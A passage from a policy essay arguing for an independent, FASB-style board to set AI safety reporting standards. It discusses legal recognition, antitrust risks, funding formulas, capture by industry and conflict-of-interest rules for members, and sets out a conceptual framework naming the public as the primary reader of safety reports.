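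State law looks more promising. If Illinois or California told its auditors to check developers against a private board's standard, the standard would have legal force without depending on an official whom the president can fire. Developers that operate nationally would probably follow it everywhere to avoid writing two sets of reports. But Congress could override the state laws, and the standard would then lose its legal backing.

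Foreign governments could do the same, as they did for the IASB. In October the UN's envoy for digital technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, called for minimum AI testing standards similar to those in accounting, with certified independent auditors, according to *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust in AI* in The Straits Times. But the Council on Foreign Relations article warns that allies will hesitate to accept an American body funded by the industry.

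A government that recognizes a private standard should keep the power to reject individual rules. Wilf-Townsend sees signs that the Supreme Court may revive limits on handing public power to private bodies. In 2024 a federal appeals court applied such limits to FINRA, barring it from expelling one brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A court has less reason to object to a board that only writes reporting rules, under a regulator that can reject them, than to a body that can shut a company down.

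Some tasks still need an agency. A private board can require a developer to report that its model helps with biological weapons, but it can't stop the release. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, argues from experience in finance that self-regulators can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. An agency would have trouble writing the standards, however. Wilf-Townsend notes that agencies struggle to match industry salaries and often take years to make a rule. Amodei's agency and Gadinis's board could coexist, much as the SEC and FASB do.

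A private board doesn't guarantee honest checking either. Wilf-Townsend cites research by Esther Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors systematically underreported pollution when factories chose and paid them. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and monitored them better, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, as the Gujarat factories originally did.

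### Whether a new body is worth having

The accounting scholar Basu doubts that FASB benefits investors at all. If that is right, copying FASB would give AI developers more paperwork for little gain. The question is hard to settle because all American public companies have followed one standard setter since 1973, leaving no similar group without one for comparison.

Even if Basu is right about investors, the conclusion may not carry over to AI. Investors can refuse to buy shares in a company whose accounts confuse them, and the largest can question its managers directly. People a model might harm can do neither, so they depend more on what the developer must publish. Researchers could also test the benefit for AI before a standard becomes compulsory, by giving one group of readers today's system cards and another group reports in the new format, and comparing how accurately each group ranks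 the models' abilities. If the second group did no better, the standard would need more work.

Meta objects for a different reason. It believes that no private or public body should govern AI and that each company should answer for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). But holding Meta responsible requires knowing how its products compare with other companies'. A reporting standard would provide that information while leaving Meta free to choose its own safeguards.

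Nvidia's Huang objects to the alarm behind the calls for oversight. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that predictions of AI destroying humanity are "not grounded on science". The case for a reporting rule doesn't depend on those predictions. If developers disclosed how they tested their models and how uncertain the results were, the reports could show that some fears were exaggerated. Meta and Nvidia both signed the White House accord, so they seem willing to accept internal controls and outside auditors when the commitment is voluntary. They may still resist even a modest binding rule. Their opposition reportedly helped stall the executive order, and a standard setter that needed federal recognition would face the same opponents.

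### The antitrust problem

The companies that want safety rules have also asked for an antitrust exemption so they can cooperate on slowing AI development, because competitors that agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law. *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, cast doubt on the companies' sincerity in September. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

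The dispute has also reached the courts. According to *Big AI*, an opinion piece in OpEdNews, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18. They claim that the companies colluded to slow down AI, depriving customers of its benefits.

These complaints are mostly about slowing down, which a reporting standard doesn't require. American courts treat an agreement among competitors to limit what they sell much more harshly than an agreement on how to measure or describe it. Two developers that both disclose how many attempts a model had on a hacking test can still race to release their next models. The danger comes from having one body handle both limits and measurement. Hassabis's body would write assessment protocols and could also coordinate a slowdown, so a legal challenge to the slowdown could affect the protocols too. A reporting board would be safer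 if its charter barred discussion of release dates, prices or the pace of development.

Even a narrow standard can hurt companies if their competitors control it. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards association's meeting with new members to vote down a plastic alternative, and the Supreme Court refused to shield the lead company from antitrust liability. A similar fight could arise over AI, because SAFA would decide which models count as "frontier" and need evaluation. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear it could shut out competitors, particularly open-source developers. A rule that required dozens of expensive tests would cost Google little but could keep a smaller company out of the market.

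An independent board would help with this, because its members would not be competitors agreeing among themselves. The board could still write a rule that favored large companies, perhaps because they send the most detailed comments or provide most of its funding. Gomez says that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is over "who writes them", a view Gadinis largely shares.

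## Paying for and overseeing an independent standard setter

Whoever appoints or pays the members of a standard-setting board could try to use that position to influence the rules. FASB and the IASB each have a parent foundation whose trustees appoint the board members, raise the money and check that the board follows its own procedures, but don't vote on standards. The two foundations differ mainly in who oversees the trustees and where the money comes from.

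### Who appoints whom

The trustees of the Financial Accounting Foundation appoint FASB's members and new trustees. The SEC has no vote on these appointments, but in its 2003 policy statement it asked the foundation to consult it first.

The IFRS Foundation has an extra layer of oversight from a Monitoring Board of public authorities, created in 2009. The foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists nine members, including the SEC, the European Commission, China's finance ministry and the British, Japanese, Korean and Brazilian regulators. The Monitoring Board approves the appointment and reappointment of the foundation's trustees. It does not approve standards or the members of the IASB and the ISSB, whom the trustees appoint.

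Gadinis writes that the regulators took a veto over "who sits on the board and nothing else". Readers could easily mistake "the board" for the IASB. The regulators also do more than veto appointments. According to IAS Plus' *Monitoring Board*, they advise the trustees on their performance and receive a written report from them every year.

The trustees run most of the selection of new trustees. According to the IFRS Foundation's *Appointment process*, an outside firm checks each candidate's background, a committee of trustees reviews the results, and all the trustees approve the recommendation before sending it to the Monitoring Board. A regulator that dislikes a member of the IASB therefore has no direct way to remove that person. It would have to persuade the trustees, or wait until their terms end and oppose their reappointment.

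### The American fee

Until 2002 FASB lived on donations, largely from audit firms and companies, and on sales of its publications. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced the donations with the compulsory charge on public companies, called the accounting support fee. Each company's bill depends on its size:

company's fee = total fee × (company's market value ÷ market value of all paying companies)

The Act divides the fee among companies in proportion to their average market values over the 12 months before the budget year. If a company is worth $6 billion and all the paying companies together are worth $60 trillion, it pays one ten-thousandth of the total fee. The SEC explains in its notice on the 2025 fee that the total fee can't exceed the standard setter's "recoverable budget expenses", and that the SEC reviews the total every year.

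The fee for 2026 totals about $29 million, 11% below the previous year's $32.8 million, according to CFO Dive (2026). FASB's budgeted expenses are $55.3 million, so the fee covers a little over half of them. The foundation can also draw on reserves and other income, such as publishing revenue.

In 2024, 8,706 companies paid a total of $42.9 million in fees to fund FASB, an average of about $4,900 each. The law requires these payments, so a company that strongly opposes a new standard cannot punish FASB by withholding its fee. Even if it could, losing a typical payment would have little effect on FASB's budget.

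### Donations and licenses in London

No single legislature can impose a fee on companies in all the countries that require IFRS. The IFRS Foundation relies on voluntary contributions and on what it earns, mostly by licensing its intellectual property. In 2025 contributions made up 60% of its £66.1 million income and earned revenue 40%. The mix differs between the two boards:

| Source of income, 2025 | IASB | ISSB |
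| --- | --- | --- |
| National contributions, including seed funding | £13.5 million (48%) | £14.3 million (38%) |
| Licensing and other earned revenue | £12.2 million (43%) | £14.4 million (38%) |
| Companies, audit firms and others | £2.6 million (9%) | £2.5 million (7%) |
| Philanthropy | £0.04 million (under 1%) | £6.6 million (17%) |
| Total income | £28.3 million | £37.8 million |
| Operating expenses | £29.6 million | £35.1 million |

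Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the four largest audit firms, each gave $865,652, together about 4% of the foundation's income. They also pay annual license fees, and their national firms in Canada, Germany and Korea are listed separately as donors of £100,000 or more each. The table's third row therefore probably understates how much the audit firms contribute.

These four firms have a stake in the rules because complicated standards create more work for auditors. But each makes the same global donation, so none can claim to be the most generous, and losing any one of them would cut the foundation's income by only about 1%. The foundation would find it harder to ignore a threat by all four to leave together.

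The larger weakness is that most countries that require the IASB's standards don't pay for them. The IFRS Foundation's *Trustees discuss strategic priorities transformation programme* (2025) puts the share that contribute at just over a quarter. A country gets the standards whether or not it contributes, so each has a reason to let others pay. The IFRS Foundation Monitoring Board (2023) supported a "non-voluntary, transparent and stable funding platform", but the foundation's 2025 accounts still describe contributions as voluntary.

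Because of the shortage, the trustees have decided to reduce each board from 14 members to 10, and the foundation cut its staff from 369 to 321 in 2025. The IFRS Foundation's *Trustees announce five year plan* (2026) adds that the foundation will ask more countries and market participants to contribute and that the IASB may draw on its reserves in the meantime. The foundation had £49.2 million in reserves at the end of 2025, enough for about nine months of spending. Its managers calculated that, without spending cuts, income would have to fall by about 57% for the foundation to run out of cash by June 2027. Those reserves give the trustees time to look for money elsewhere if they refuse a donor's demand.

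Donors have also influenced where the ISSB works. Its seed funding came through agreements with parties in Canada, China, Germany and Japan, and these included commitments on staffing and activities in particular places. The ISSB will open an office in Geneva in 2027 as its new seat, and the trustees thanked Swiss authorities and private donors for their support. Influence over an office's location is less worrying than influence over the content of a standard, but a government that pays for an office could later withdraw the money. Much of the seed funding was due to end in 2026, but in August the foundation announced that it had secured enough for the ISSB to deliver its priorities through 2031.

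### What changed in 2001

Under the IASB's predecessor, national accountancy bodies sent part-time delegates to the board and paid much of its costs. A delegate who voted for an unpopular rule had to justify it to the body that sent him. The 2001 restructuring put the foundation between the board and the profession, so the accountancy bodies could no longer recall a member over a vote they disliked.

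Gadinis describes the board as "severed from the industry that paid for it". Its members' jobs were separate from the industry, but audit firms and companies kept funding the foundation. In early 2001 the foundation's chairman, Paul Volcker, asked Enron for $500,000 over five years. In an email that senators made public a year later, an Enron auditor relayed an executive's question about whether the money would bring access to the rule-making process. Enron never paid. The executive asked this even though donors no longer had any formal role in choosing the board.

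After the restructuring, the trustees could take money without giving the donor a seat. The Monitoring Board, created eight years later, added a check on the trustees, but neither change gave the IASB a reliable income.

### How regulators apply pressure

SEC chair Paul Atkins raised the IASB's weak finances in a speech in Paris in September 2025. In 2007 the SEC had stopped requiring foreign companies that use IFRS to show how their figures would differ under GAAP. Atkins warned that the SEC might review that decision if the IASB did not receive "full, stable funding", according to Thomson Reuters' *Chair Paul Atkins SEC May Reconsider Foreign Companies Use of Global Accounting*. He also urged the IFRS Foundation to put the accounting board's work ahead of "specious and speculative issues", according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies’ Accounting Flexibility* (2025),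 which links the remark to the ISSB's climate rules.

Part of this is ordinary oversight, since a regulator that relies on another body's standards should care whether that body can pay its staff. Cooley's *SEC Chair Atkins Urges IFRS Foundation to Forego ISSB Support* shows that the SEC cited the foundation's ability to obtain stable funding when it made the 2007 decision. Lugo (2026), in *Outlook 2026*, shares the concern and argues that the ISSB may be diverting resources and attention from the accounting board.

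The 2025 accounts don't clearly support that argument. The ISSB had a surplus of £2.5 million, while the IASB had a deficit of £1.4 million. These figures depend partly on how the foundation divides shared costs, and the accounts can't show how the trustees divide their attention. But donors designate their contributions for one board or the other, so closing the ISSB wouldn't automatically give the IASB more money. It might leave the IASB paying more of the shared costs. The US government isn't helping to cover the shortfall either. The American donors on the foundation's 2025 list are charities, companies and the accountants' institute.

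Atkins's threat relied on the SEC's control over which accounting standards foreign companies can use in American markets, not on his seat on the Monitoring Board. The foundation has since published each board's expenses and a five-year plan that funds the boards separately. It has also kept the ISSB. It is unclear how much of this was a response to Atkins, since the foundation had already started reorganizing in 2024.

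Atkins's request to FASB was milder. On May 5, 2026, the SEC proposed letting public companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, issued that day, he encouraged FASB to consider changing its interim reporting rules to require only material information, meaning information that matters to investors. Cohn (2026), in *FASB chair plans for new standards, semiannual reporting*, reports that by mid-July FASB's chair, Richard Jones, was planning for the likelihood of a semiannual option.

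This is weak evidence of improper influence. If companies could stop filing quarterly reports, FASB would have to look at its interim rules anyway. Atkins also made the request in public and didn't dictate the answer. Still, FASB knew that the request came from the head of the agency that recognizes its standards and reviews its fee every spring.

Budget review goes further at the PCAOB, the auditors' regulator, which also has a compulsory fee but needs SEC approval for its whole budget. The SEC sent comments on the 2026 budget in a "passback" letter in November 2025, before the PCAOB's members adopted it. The final budget was $362.1 million, down 9.4%, according to Deloitte's *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget* (2026). It cut the chair's pay by 52% and the other members' by 42%. Some observers told CFO Dive that the SEC was trying to restrict the PCAOB's enforcement work.

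FASB's fee fell in the same year, but its budget barely changed and its board and staff got an average raise of 3%. Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor, told CFO Dive that the SEC wants FASB to "do more with less" and the PCAOB to "do less with less". A compulsory fee protects a board from pressure by the companies that pay, but the official who approves the fee can still pressure the board. An AI law could let a regulator check that the fee doesn't exceed the board's actual costs while leaving salaries and the agenda to the trustees. It could also require the regulator to publish any request it makes about a particular rule.

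### Splitting the bill among five AI developers

Suppose a board that writes reporting rules for AI costs $40 million a year, roughly what the IASB spends, and five developers pay for all of it. One way to divide the bill is by revenue from AI. Another is by training compute, the amount of computation each developer uses to train its models. The revenue and compute figures below are invented:

| Developer | AI revenue | Fee by revenue | Share of training compute | Fee by compute |
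| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $60 billion | $16.0 million (40%) | 30% | $12 million |
| B | $50 billion | $13.3 million (33%) | 15% | $6 million |
| C | $25 billion | $6.7 million (17%) | 35% | $14 million |
| D | $10 billion | $2.7 million (7%) | 15% | $6 million |
| E | $5 billion | $1.3 million (3%) | 5% | $2 million |

A pays the largest share of the bill under the revenue formula, at 40%, and C does under the compute formula, at 35%. The shares would change with different figures, but the largest of five payers always pays at least 20%.

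Nvidia was probably the largest payer of FASB's fee for 2026. Its average market value in 2025 was somewhere near $4 trillion, out of roughly $60 trillion for all US-listed companies, which would make its share of the fee 6% or 7%, or just under $2 million. Since the fee covers only about half of FASB's expenses, Nvidia would be funding less than 4% of the board's work. Even if all developers paid equally, an AI board would need at least 15 of them to keep the largest share of its fee below 7%.

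The $16 million is less than 0.03% of A's revenue, but without it the board would have to lay off much of its staff. If payment is voluntary, as it presumably would be at SAFA, A wouldn't need to make a threat, because the board's members would already fear losing the money if a rule drove A away. A compulsory fee would remove that fear, although A could still ask Congress to cut the fee.

Revenue is probably a better basis for the fee than compute. Auditors already check it, though a company like Google would have to separate its AI revenue from its advertising revenue. Compute tracks risk more closely, and a fee based on it would also cover a developer that trains powerful models and gives them away. But developers tend to keep their compute figures confidential, and the fee would give them a reason to undercount, for instance by leaving out failed training runs.

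Capping each developer's share works badly with so few payers, because it lowers the largest developer's bill by raising the smallest's. With a 25% cap on the revenue formula, A, B and C would each pay $10 million. D and E would have to cover the other $10 million, and E's bill would rise from $1.3 million to $3.3 million.

Charging other companies too would help more. If 1,000 large business customers paid $20,000 each, they would cover half the budget, and A's share would fall to 20%. They have a reason to contribute, since they would use the reports to choose between models. But each customer would be tempted to let the others pay, as most countries that use IFRS do, so charging them would probably require a law as well. License income would take time to grow, because few people would pay to use a standard that developers haven't adopted yet.

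Without a law, the board's best protection is to collect money in advance. With a year's spending in reserve, it could replace A's $16 million a year for two and a half years. The five developers could also pay for the first five years up front, putting $200 million into a fund that only the trustees control. A developer that quit in the second year could not take its money back. The pressure would return as the fund ran down, as it did for the ISSB when its seed funding was about to end. The trustees would therefore need to find the next source of money well before the fifth year.

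## Staffing the board without capture by the industry

A board with secure funding can still write rules that suit the industry. Its members have to understand the subject, and most people who understand it learned it at the companies the rules will bind. They may bring those companies' assumptions and interests with them, a problem known as expertise capture.

Limits on board members' investments remove financial interests but don't change the assumptions members bring from industry. An engineer who joins the board after six years at a developer that always reports a model's best result out of four attempts could sell her shares in the developer and still see no need for a rule on attempts, because she is used to testing that way.

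### The goodwill rule

Ramanna (2015), in *Thin Political Markets*, estimates that only 5 to 50 people in the world are true experts on any one accounting issue, and that they usually have the most money at stake. His main example is goodwill, the amount a company pays for another business beyond the value of its net assets. Before 2001, American companies had to deduct this cost from their profits over several years. A buyer with $100 million of goodwill might report $10 million less profit every year for a decade, which made acquisitions look less attractive.

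On May 31, 2000, representatives of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and three big audit firms attended a meeting at FASB's offices. The banks, which earn fees from acquisitions, suggested that companies drop the yearly expense and record a loss only if their managers estimated that the goodwill had fallen below its recorded value. The audit firms agreed, and in 2001 FASB adopted a rule that largely followed this suggestion. Ramanna and a coauthor later studied companies that very likely should have recorded a loss and found that only 31% had.

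Ramanna shows who was involved and what rule followed, but not what FASB would have decided without the banks. FASB's members were already full-time and independent of their old employers, so rules about who sits on a board can't solve the whole problem. A board also needs enough knowledge of its own to challenge outside experts.

### Safeguards at FASB and the IASB

FASB's seven members serve five-year terms, renewable once, except for the chair, who serves a single seven-year term. *The Social Value of FASB* (Waymire and Basu, 2022) says that the SEC has been able to suggest and interview candidates since 2007.

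The limits on investments are unusually strict. Lugo reports in *FASB Chair Hopefuls Face a Conflicts Test Tougher Than Congress* that finalists may have to list everything they own and sell conflicting investments before their first day. These can include shares in individual companies, since a new accounting standard could change almost any company's profits. The foundation steers members toward diversified funds instead.

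The following people sit on FASB as of December 2026:

| Member | Main background before joining |
| --- | --- |
| Richard Jones (chair) | Auditor, Ernst & Young |
| Hillary Salo (vice chair) | Auditor, KPMG; then FASB staff |
| Susan Cosper | Auditor, PwC; then FASB staff |
| Marsha Hunt | Preparer, the engine maker Cummins |
| Frederick Cannon | Investment research, Keefe, Bruyette & Woods |
| Joyce Joseph | Financial analysis, Standard & Poor's |
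| Catherine Shakespeare | Academic, University of Michigan |

Shakespeare joined the board in July (Deloitte, *FAF Board of Trustees Announces Appointments*, 2025), and Cannon began a second term the same month (Accounting Today, *FAF names new leaders and board members*). Salo will become chair when Jones's term ends in mid-2027 (CFO Dive). Both Salo and Jones are former partners of big audit firms.

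The IASB doesn't let its full-time members keep a right to return to their old employers. Lugo writes that for other conflicts, the board generally has members declare them and stay out of the decision. The IASB's constitution calls for a mix of auditors, academics, and preparers and users of accounts, but the fixed quotas are geographic. When the board had 14 seats, Asia-Oceania, Europe and the Americas got four each, Africa got one, and one was open to any region. The trustees decided to cut the board to ten members, which means these quotas are smaller.

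### Do members' backgrounds affect the rules?

Allen and Ramanna (2013), in *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, looked for a link between the backgrounds of FASB's members and the standards they proposed. They collected 149 exposure drafts (the proposed standards that FASB publishes for comment) from 1973 to 2007 and built a database of all 39 people who served on the board in that period.

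They judged the drafts using 908 comment letters from the largest audit firms. They checked whether each letter warned that a draft would make accounts less reliable, or said it would make them more relevant to readers' decisions. The earlier a letter raised the point, the higher it scored. A 1,000-word letter that first warned about reliability at word 100 would score 0.9, and one with no such warning would score zero.

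When more of the board's members came from investment banking or investment management, auditors who wrote letters about its proposals tended to see them as more relevant but less reliable. When these members' share of the board was one standard deviation higher, the scores for lost reliability and added relevance were each higher by almost three-quarters of their average. The averages were low, at 0.07 for lost reliability and 0.04 for added relevance, because at least half of the letters scored zero on each measure. Allen and Ramanna attribute the pattern partly to finance veterans' preference for fair values, which are estimates of what an asset is worth now.

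They found no clear effect for former auditors, who held about 40% of the seats on average, but that result is fragile. The researchers repeated the analysis 39 times, leaving out a different member each time, and removing either of two people made an effect appear in some of the tests. The finance result held up in all 39 repetitions.

The study provides less evidence about capture than its topic suggests. Allen and Ramanna didn't test the effect of having worked at a company that prepares accounts, which would be the closest parallel to having worked at an AI developer. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. FASB had no members from finance until about the mid-1990s, and by 2007 they held just under 30% of the seats, but the growth of the finance industry could have brought both more bankers onto the board and more demand for fair values. Still, the study gives some reason to think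 that filling a seat from a different profession can change the rules, even when the new member represents the readers of accounts.

A mix of professions doesn't guarantee a mix of opinions. Chakravarthy's doctoral paper *The Ideological Homogenization of the FASB* (2014) compared 762 votes by FASB members with the positions of the members' sponsoring groups, such as the accountants' institute. Members chosen after FASB finished its main statement of accounting concepts in 1985 voted less like their sponsors than earlier members had, and more like one another. In 149 votes on later fair-value standards, all but one of the dissenters called for even more use of fair values.

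A reformer would want the first change, since members should not vote to suit their old profession. But a board whose members all think alike may miss the weaknesses in a rule. Chakravarthy couldn't observe how the trustees chose members, so he can't rule out that outside politics produced the same pattern. For an AI board, the trustees could ask candidates about disputed questions, such as whether every developer should run a common test, and avoid appointing seven people who give the same answer.

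### Schwarcz's criticism of FASB

The Duke law professor Steven Schwarcz argues in *Rethinking Private Ordering* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that FASB's members have a conflict of interest because they must comply with the standards they write. This seems wrong for full-time members, who no longer prepare or audit companies' accounts, though some may expect to return to that work.

His complaint about FASB's priorities is stronger. He writes that over the past decade the board has put simplifying its standards ahead of changes investors have long requested, such as better reporting of the intangible assets that companies develop themselves. Simplification saves companies and auditors work, but it can also benefit investors, who ultimately bear a company's accounting costs. The board's choice of projects alone therefore doesn't prove capture.

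Schwarcz wants the SEC to approve each standard before it takes effect. This would give the public a check on a captured board, but it would also give the president's appointees a veto over every rule. He also proposes replacing one or more of the auditors and preparers with people who represent investors, according to Duke Law School's *Private ordering* (2026). Auditors and preparers now hold four of the seven seats, so replacing one would end their majority. For AI, I prefer replacing members, because it would weaken the industry's hold on the board without giving the White House control over the rules.

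### Where AI expertise sits

The names that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly considering for SAFA suggest how small the pool of candidates is. ETV Bharat reports that the companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser, about becoming chief executive, and have contacted Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. 李 adds the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg, and names Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano as possible scientific advisers. The companies had not yet approached everyone on the list.

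The possible leaders come mostly from government and business, while the possible scientific advisers come from the small field of AI labs and evaluators. Barnes and Christiano both used to work at OpenAI. Barnes now runs METR, which tests OpenAI's models, and Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the US government's AI testing center. These ties don't show that either would favor a developer, and a rule excluding everyone with such ties would exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model.

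Evaluators also have a conflict of interest that auditors mostly don't, because they depend on developers for access. A public company that fires its audit firm has to hire another, while a developer can usually refuse outside testing altogether. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, but either company could withdraw that promise. So even an evaluator's employee who owns no shares in any developer may hesitate to support a rule that developers dislike.

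Equity holdings are a bigger obstacle to board independence in AI than in accounting. An audit partner who joins FASB can sell listed shares in a day. AI researchers often receive much of their pay in shares or options, and those at private companies may need the company's consent to sell.

The IASB's method of disclosure and recusal would also work badly for an AI board. An IASB member who owned shares in an oil company could skip a decision on accounting for oil reserves and still vote on most other matters. Almost every rule on AI safety reports would affect every developer, so a member with OpenAI shares would have to sit out nearly all of the board's work.

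### Draft rules for an AI board

An AI board with seven full-time members could start from these rules:

| Subject | Draft rule |
| --- | --- |
| Divestment | Before their first vote, members sell all shares, options and other financial interests in AI developers, evaluators and major chip suppliers. They may keep broad index funds. |
| Cooling-off | For their first year, members do not vote on any proposal they worked on for a former employer. For a year after leaving, they accept no job or fee from a developer, and the board keeps paying their salary. |
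| Seats | No more than two members worked for a developer in the past five years, and they come from different developers. No more than one comes from an evaluator. At least two come from groups that use the reports, such as insurers, large customers and public health agencies. Every rule needs four votes. |
| Secondments | Members cannot be on loan from an employer. Technical staff can, for up to a year, if the board pays them. They explain how tests work but do not draft rules or see other developers' confidential information. |

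The divestment rule would cost some candidates far more than they could earn on the board. If a researcher sold $10 million of shares and the price then tripled, she would have given up $20 million. Putting the shares in a blind trust instead wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, because she would know which shares she had put into it. Nor would a promise to give future gains to charity, since she would still lose money if a strict rule made the shares fall. Federal officials who have to sell investments can often defer the capital gains tax, but members of a private board can't unless Congress extends that benefit to them.

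A developer could also keep a critic off the board by refusing to let her sell her shares. The board could let such a candidate advise it without a vote until she sold them. The rule would probably still favor academics and others who never held much equity, which isn't entirely bad.

Letting board members hold index funds leaves a small conflict of interest. If Nvidia makes up about 6.5% of a fund, a member with $1 million in it indirectly owns $65,000 of Nvidia. A rule that cut Nvidia's value by 1% would cost that member $650, which seems too little to worry about.

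Paying former members their salaries for another year would be affordable. If each member earned $1 million and served one five-year term, an average of 1.4 members would leave each year, and the payments would total $1.4 million, or 3.5% of a $40 million budget. Enforcing the restriction would be harder because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California, where most contracts that stop people from taking a job are unenforceable. The board could keep departing members on its payroll for the year, but they could still resign, give up the money and join an AI company. A state law that applied the restriction to board members would prevent this.

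A longer break before joining would weaken members' ties to their old employers but also make their knowledge less current. Test methods can change within months, so a researcher who had spent two years away might not know how developers now run their evaluations. The draft therefore restricts members' votes on particular proposals in their first year instead of requiring a gap between jobs.

Under the limits on seats, former developer and evaluator employees could hold at most three seats, one fewer than the votes needed to pass a rule. But a majority of members might then never have run a test on a frontier model. A member from the insurance industry may know exactly what she wants from a report without knowing whether a developer can measure it. She would have to rely on the board's staff, who need to be good enough to tell her when a developer exaggerates how hard something is to measure.

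Secondments would bring in some of that knowledge, and FASB already borrows staff from accounting firms. But an engineer on loan from Google would expect to go back, and might avoid contradicting her future boss. She might also learn about OpenAI's methods, so under the draft she couldn't see other developers' confidential information. The board therefore couldn't ask her to compare Google's methods with a competitor's unpublished ones. Permanent staff would have to do that work, and the board would need to pay enough to keep them.

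## Deciding what makes an AI safety report useful

Even a well-chosen board needs agreed grounds for preferring one rule to another. Accounting boards set these out in a conceptual framework, which identifies the reader and purpose of the accounts and lists the properties that make information useful. FASB's predecessor never managed to base its rules on one. According to Waymire and Basu, the accountants' institute set up a second committee, under Robert Trueblood, to work on this problem while the Wheat group redesigned the board. Trueblood's committee recommended that FASB develop a framework.

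Suppose an AI standards board is debating whether developers must report how many attempts a model had on a hacking test. Under a framework, its members must ask whether the number would help the intended reader enough to justify the cost of reporting it. A member who votes yes will then find it awkward to vote no on a similar rule that her former employer dislikes.

Companies don't report under the framework itself. FASB's concepts are not part of GAAP, and the IASB's framework does not override any IASB standard. The IASB can write a standard that departs from the framework, but it must explain why.

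### The accounting hierarchy

In 2010 FASB and the IASB agreed on a shared list of qualitative characteristics, the properties that make reported information useful to investors, lenders and other creditors deciding whether to put money into a company.

| Characteristic | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Relevance | The information can change a reader's decision, because it helps to predict something or to check an earlier prediction. |
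| Faithful representation | The information depicts what it claims to depict. As far as possible, it is complete, neutral and free from error. |
| Comparability | Readers can see how companies, or two years of one company, resemble each other and differ. |
| Verifiability | Knowledgeable, independent observers could broadly agree that the depiction is faithful. |
| Timeliness | The information arrives early enough to affect decisions. |
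| Understandability | The presentation is clear and concise for readers who know something about business and study the accounts carefully. |

The boards call relevance and faithful representation "fundamental", because information that lacks either one is of no use. The other four qualities are "enhancing", meaning they make useful information more useful but cannot make irrelevant or misleading information useful. Even if information has all six qualities, a board should not require it unless its benefits justify the cost of producing it.

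An estimate that later proves wrong can still count as "free from error", provided the company called it an estimate, explained its limits and made no mistakes in choosing and applying the method.

### Why "reliability" disappeared

FASB's earlier list, from 1980, paired relevance with reliability. Reliable information had to be verifiable, neutral and faithful to what it described. The 2010 version replaced reliability with faithful representation as a fundamental characteristic and moved verifiability down to the enhancing characteristics.

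Suppose a bank pays $10 million for a bond that rarely trades, and its managers later use a model to value it at $14 million. Anyone can check the purchase price against the invoice. An investor would rather know the current value, but two experts might disagree about it by millions. Doubts about verifying the $14 million counted against one of the two main qualities on the old list, but the figure can pass both fundamental tests on the new list if the bank describes its estimate properly.

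FASB said that people had misunderstood "reliability" and that the new term made the original intent clearer. Some had taken the word to mean precision, or verifiability alone. In *Unreliable Accounts* (2022), Ramanna, who also wrote the goodwill study, uses archives and interviews with regulators to argue that the change also served to legitimize fair values, such as the bank's $14 million estimate. Waymire and Basu share his concern. Managers whose pay depends on profits have a reason to overstate them, and figures that outsiders can verify leave less room to do so. They also cite research by Erb and Pelger, who found that FASB's staff and some of its members exploited confusion about the word to redefine it.

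Waymire and Basu add that most of the accounting violations alleged in recent lawsuits against large American auditors involve valuations of items such as stock options and goodwill. Lawsuits are imperfect evidence, since lawyers target the largest numbers and an allegation may be false. The IASB partly conceded in 2018, when it put a reference to prudence back into its framework, but it kept "faithful representation".

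For AI, the objectors have the better case. A bank's auditor has to examine the $14 million estimate, and the bond may later sell at a price that shows the managers were wrong. But a developer's judgment that its model could not help build a biological weapon may be neither audited nor clearly tested by later events.

### Who the report is for

A framework's choice of reader affects what goes into the report. A section on cyberattacks could serve four different readers:

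| Reader | Decision | What the section would emphasize |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The public | Whether to prepare for attacks or press for stronger safeguards | What an attacker could do with the model, how well the safeguards hold and what has already gone wrong |
| A regulator | Whether the developer broke a rule | Full test records, including details too dangerous to publish |
| A business customer | Whether to connect the model to its own systems | How often the model leaks data or obeys malicious instructions hidden in a document |
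| An investor | Whether to own the shares | The likely cost of lawsuits, delays and safeguards |

Investors are now an audience for AI safety reports. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, around the time California sued OpenAI over its safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable. But an investor could reasonably ignore a danger that would harm other people but never cost the company anything.

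The accounting boards chose readers who have to rely on published accounts because they can't demand information from the company. The public should be the primary reader of a safety report for the same reason, since a regulator can order a developer to hand over its records and a large customer can ask for them before signing a contract. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic named the same reader when it published measurements of its research in September, writing that "the public needs more information".

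"The public" is a vague description of a report's readers, though. An accounting board can test whether information is relevant by asking if it would help an investor decide whether to buy. A draft statement of purpose for AI could therefore name both the readers and their decisions: *A safety report helps people whom a model could seriously harm, and those who act for them, to judge how dangerous the model is and how well its developer controls it, so that they can protect themselves or demand better protection.* "Those who act for them" would include public health agencies, hospital security teams and legislators, who are also the most likely to read the report.

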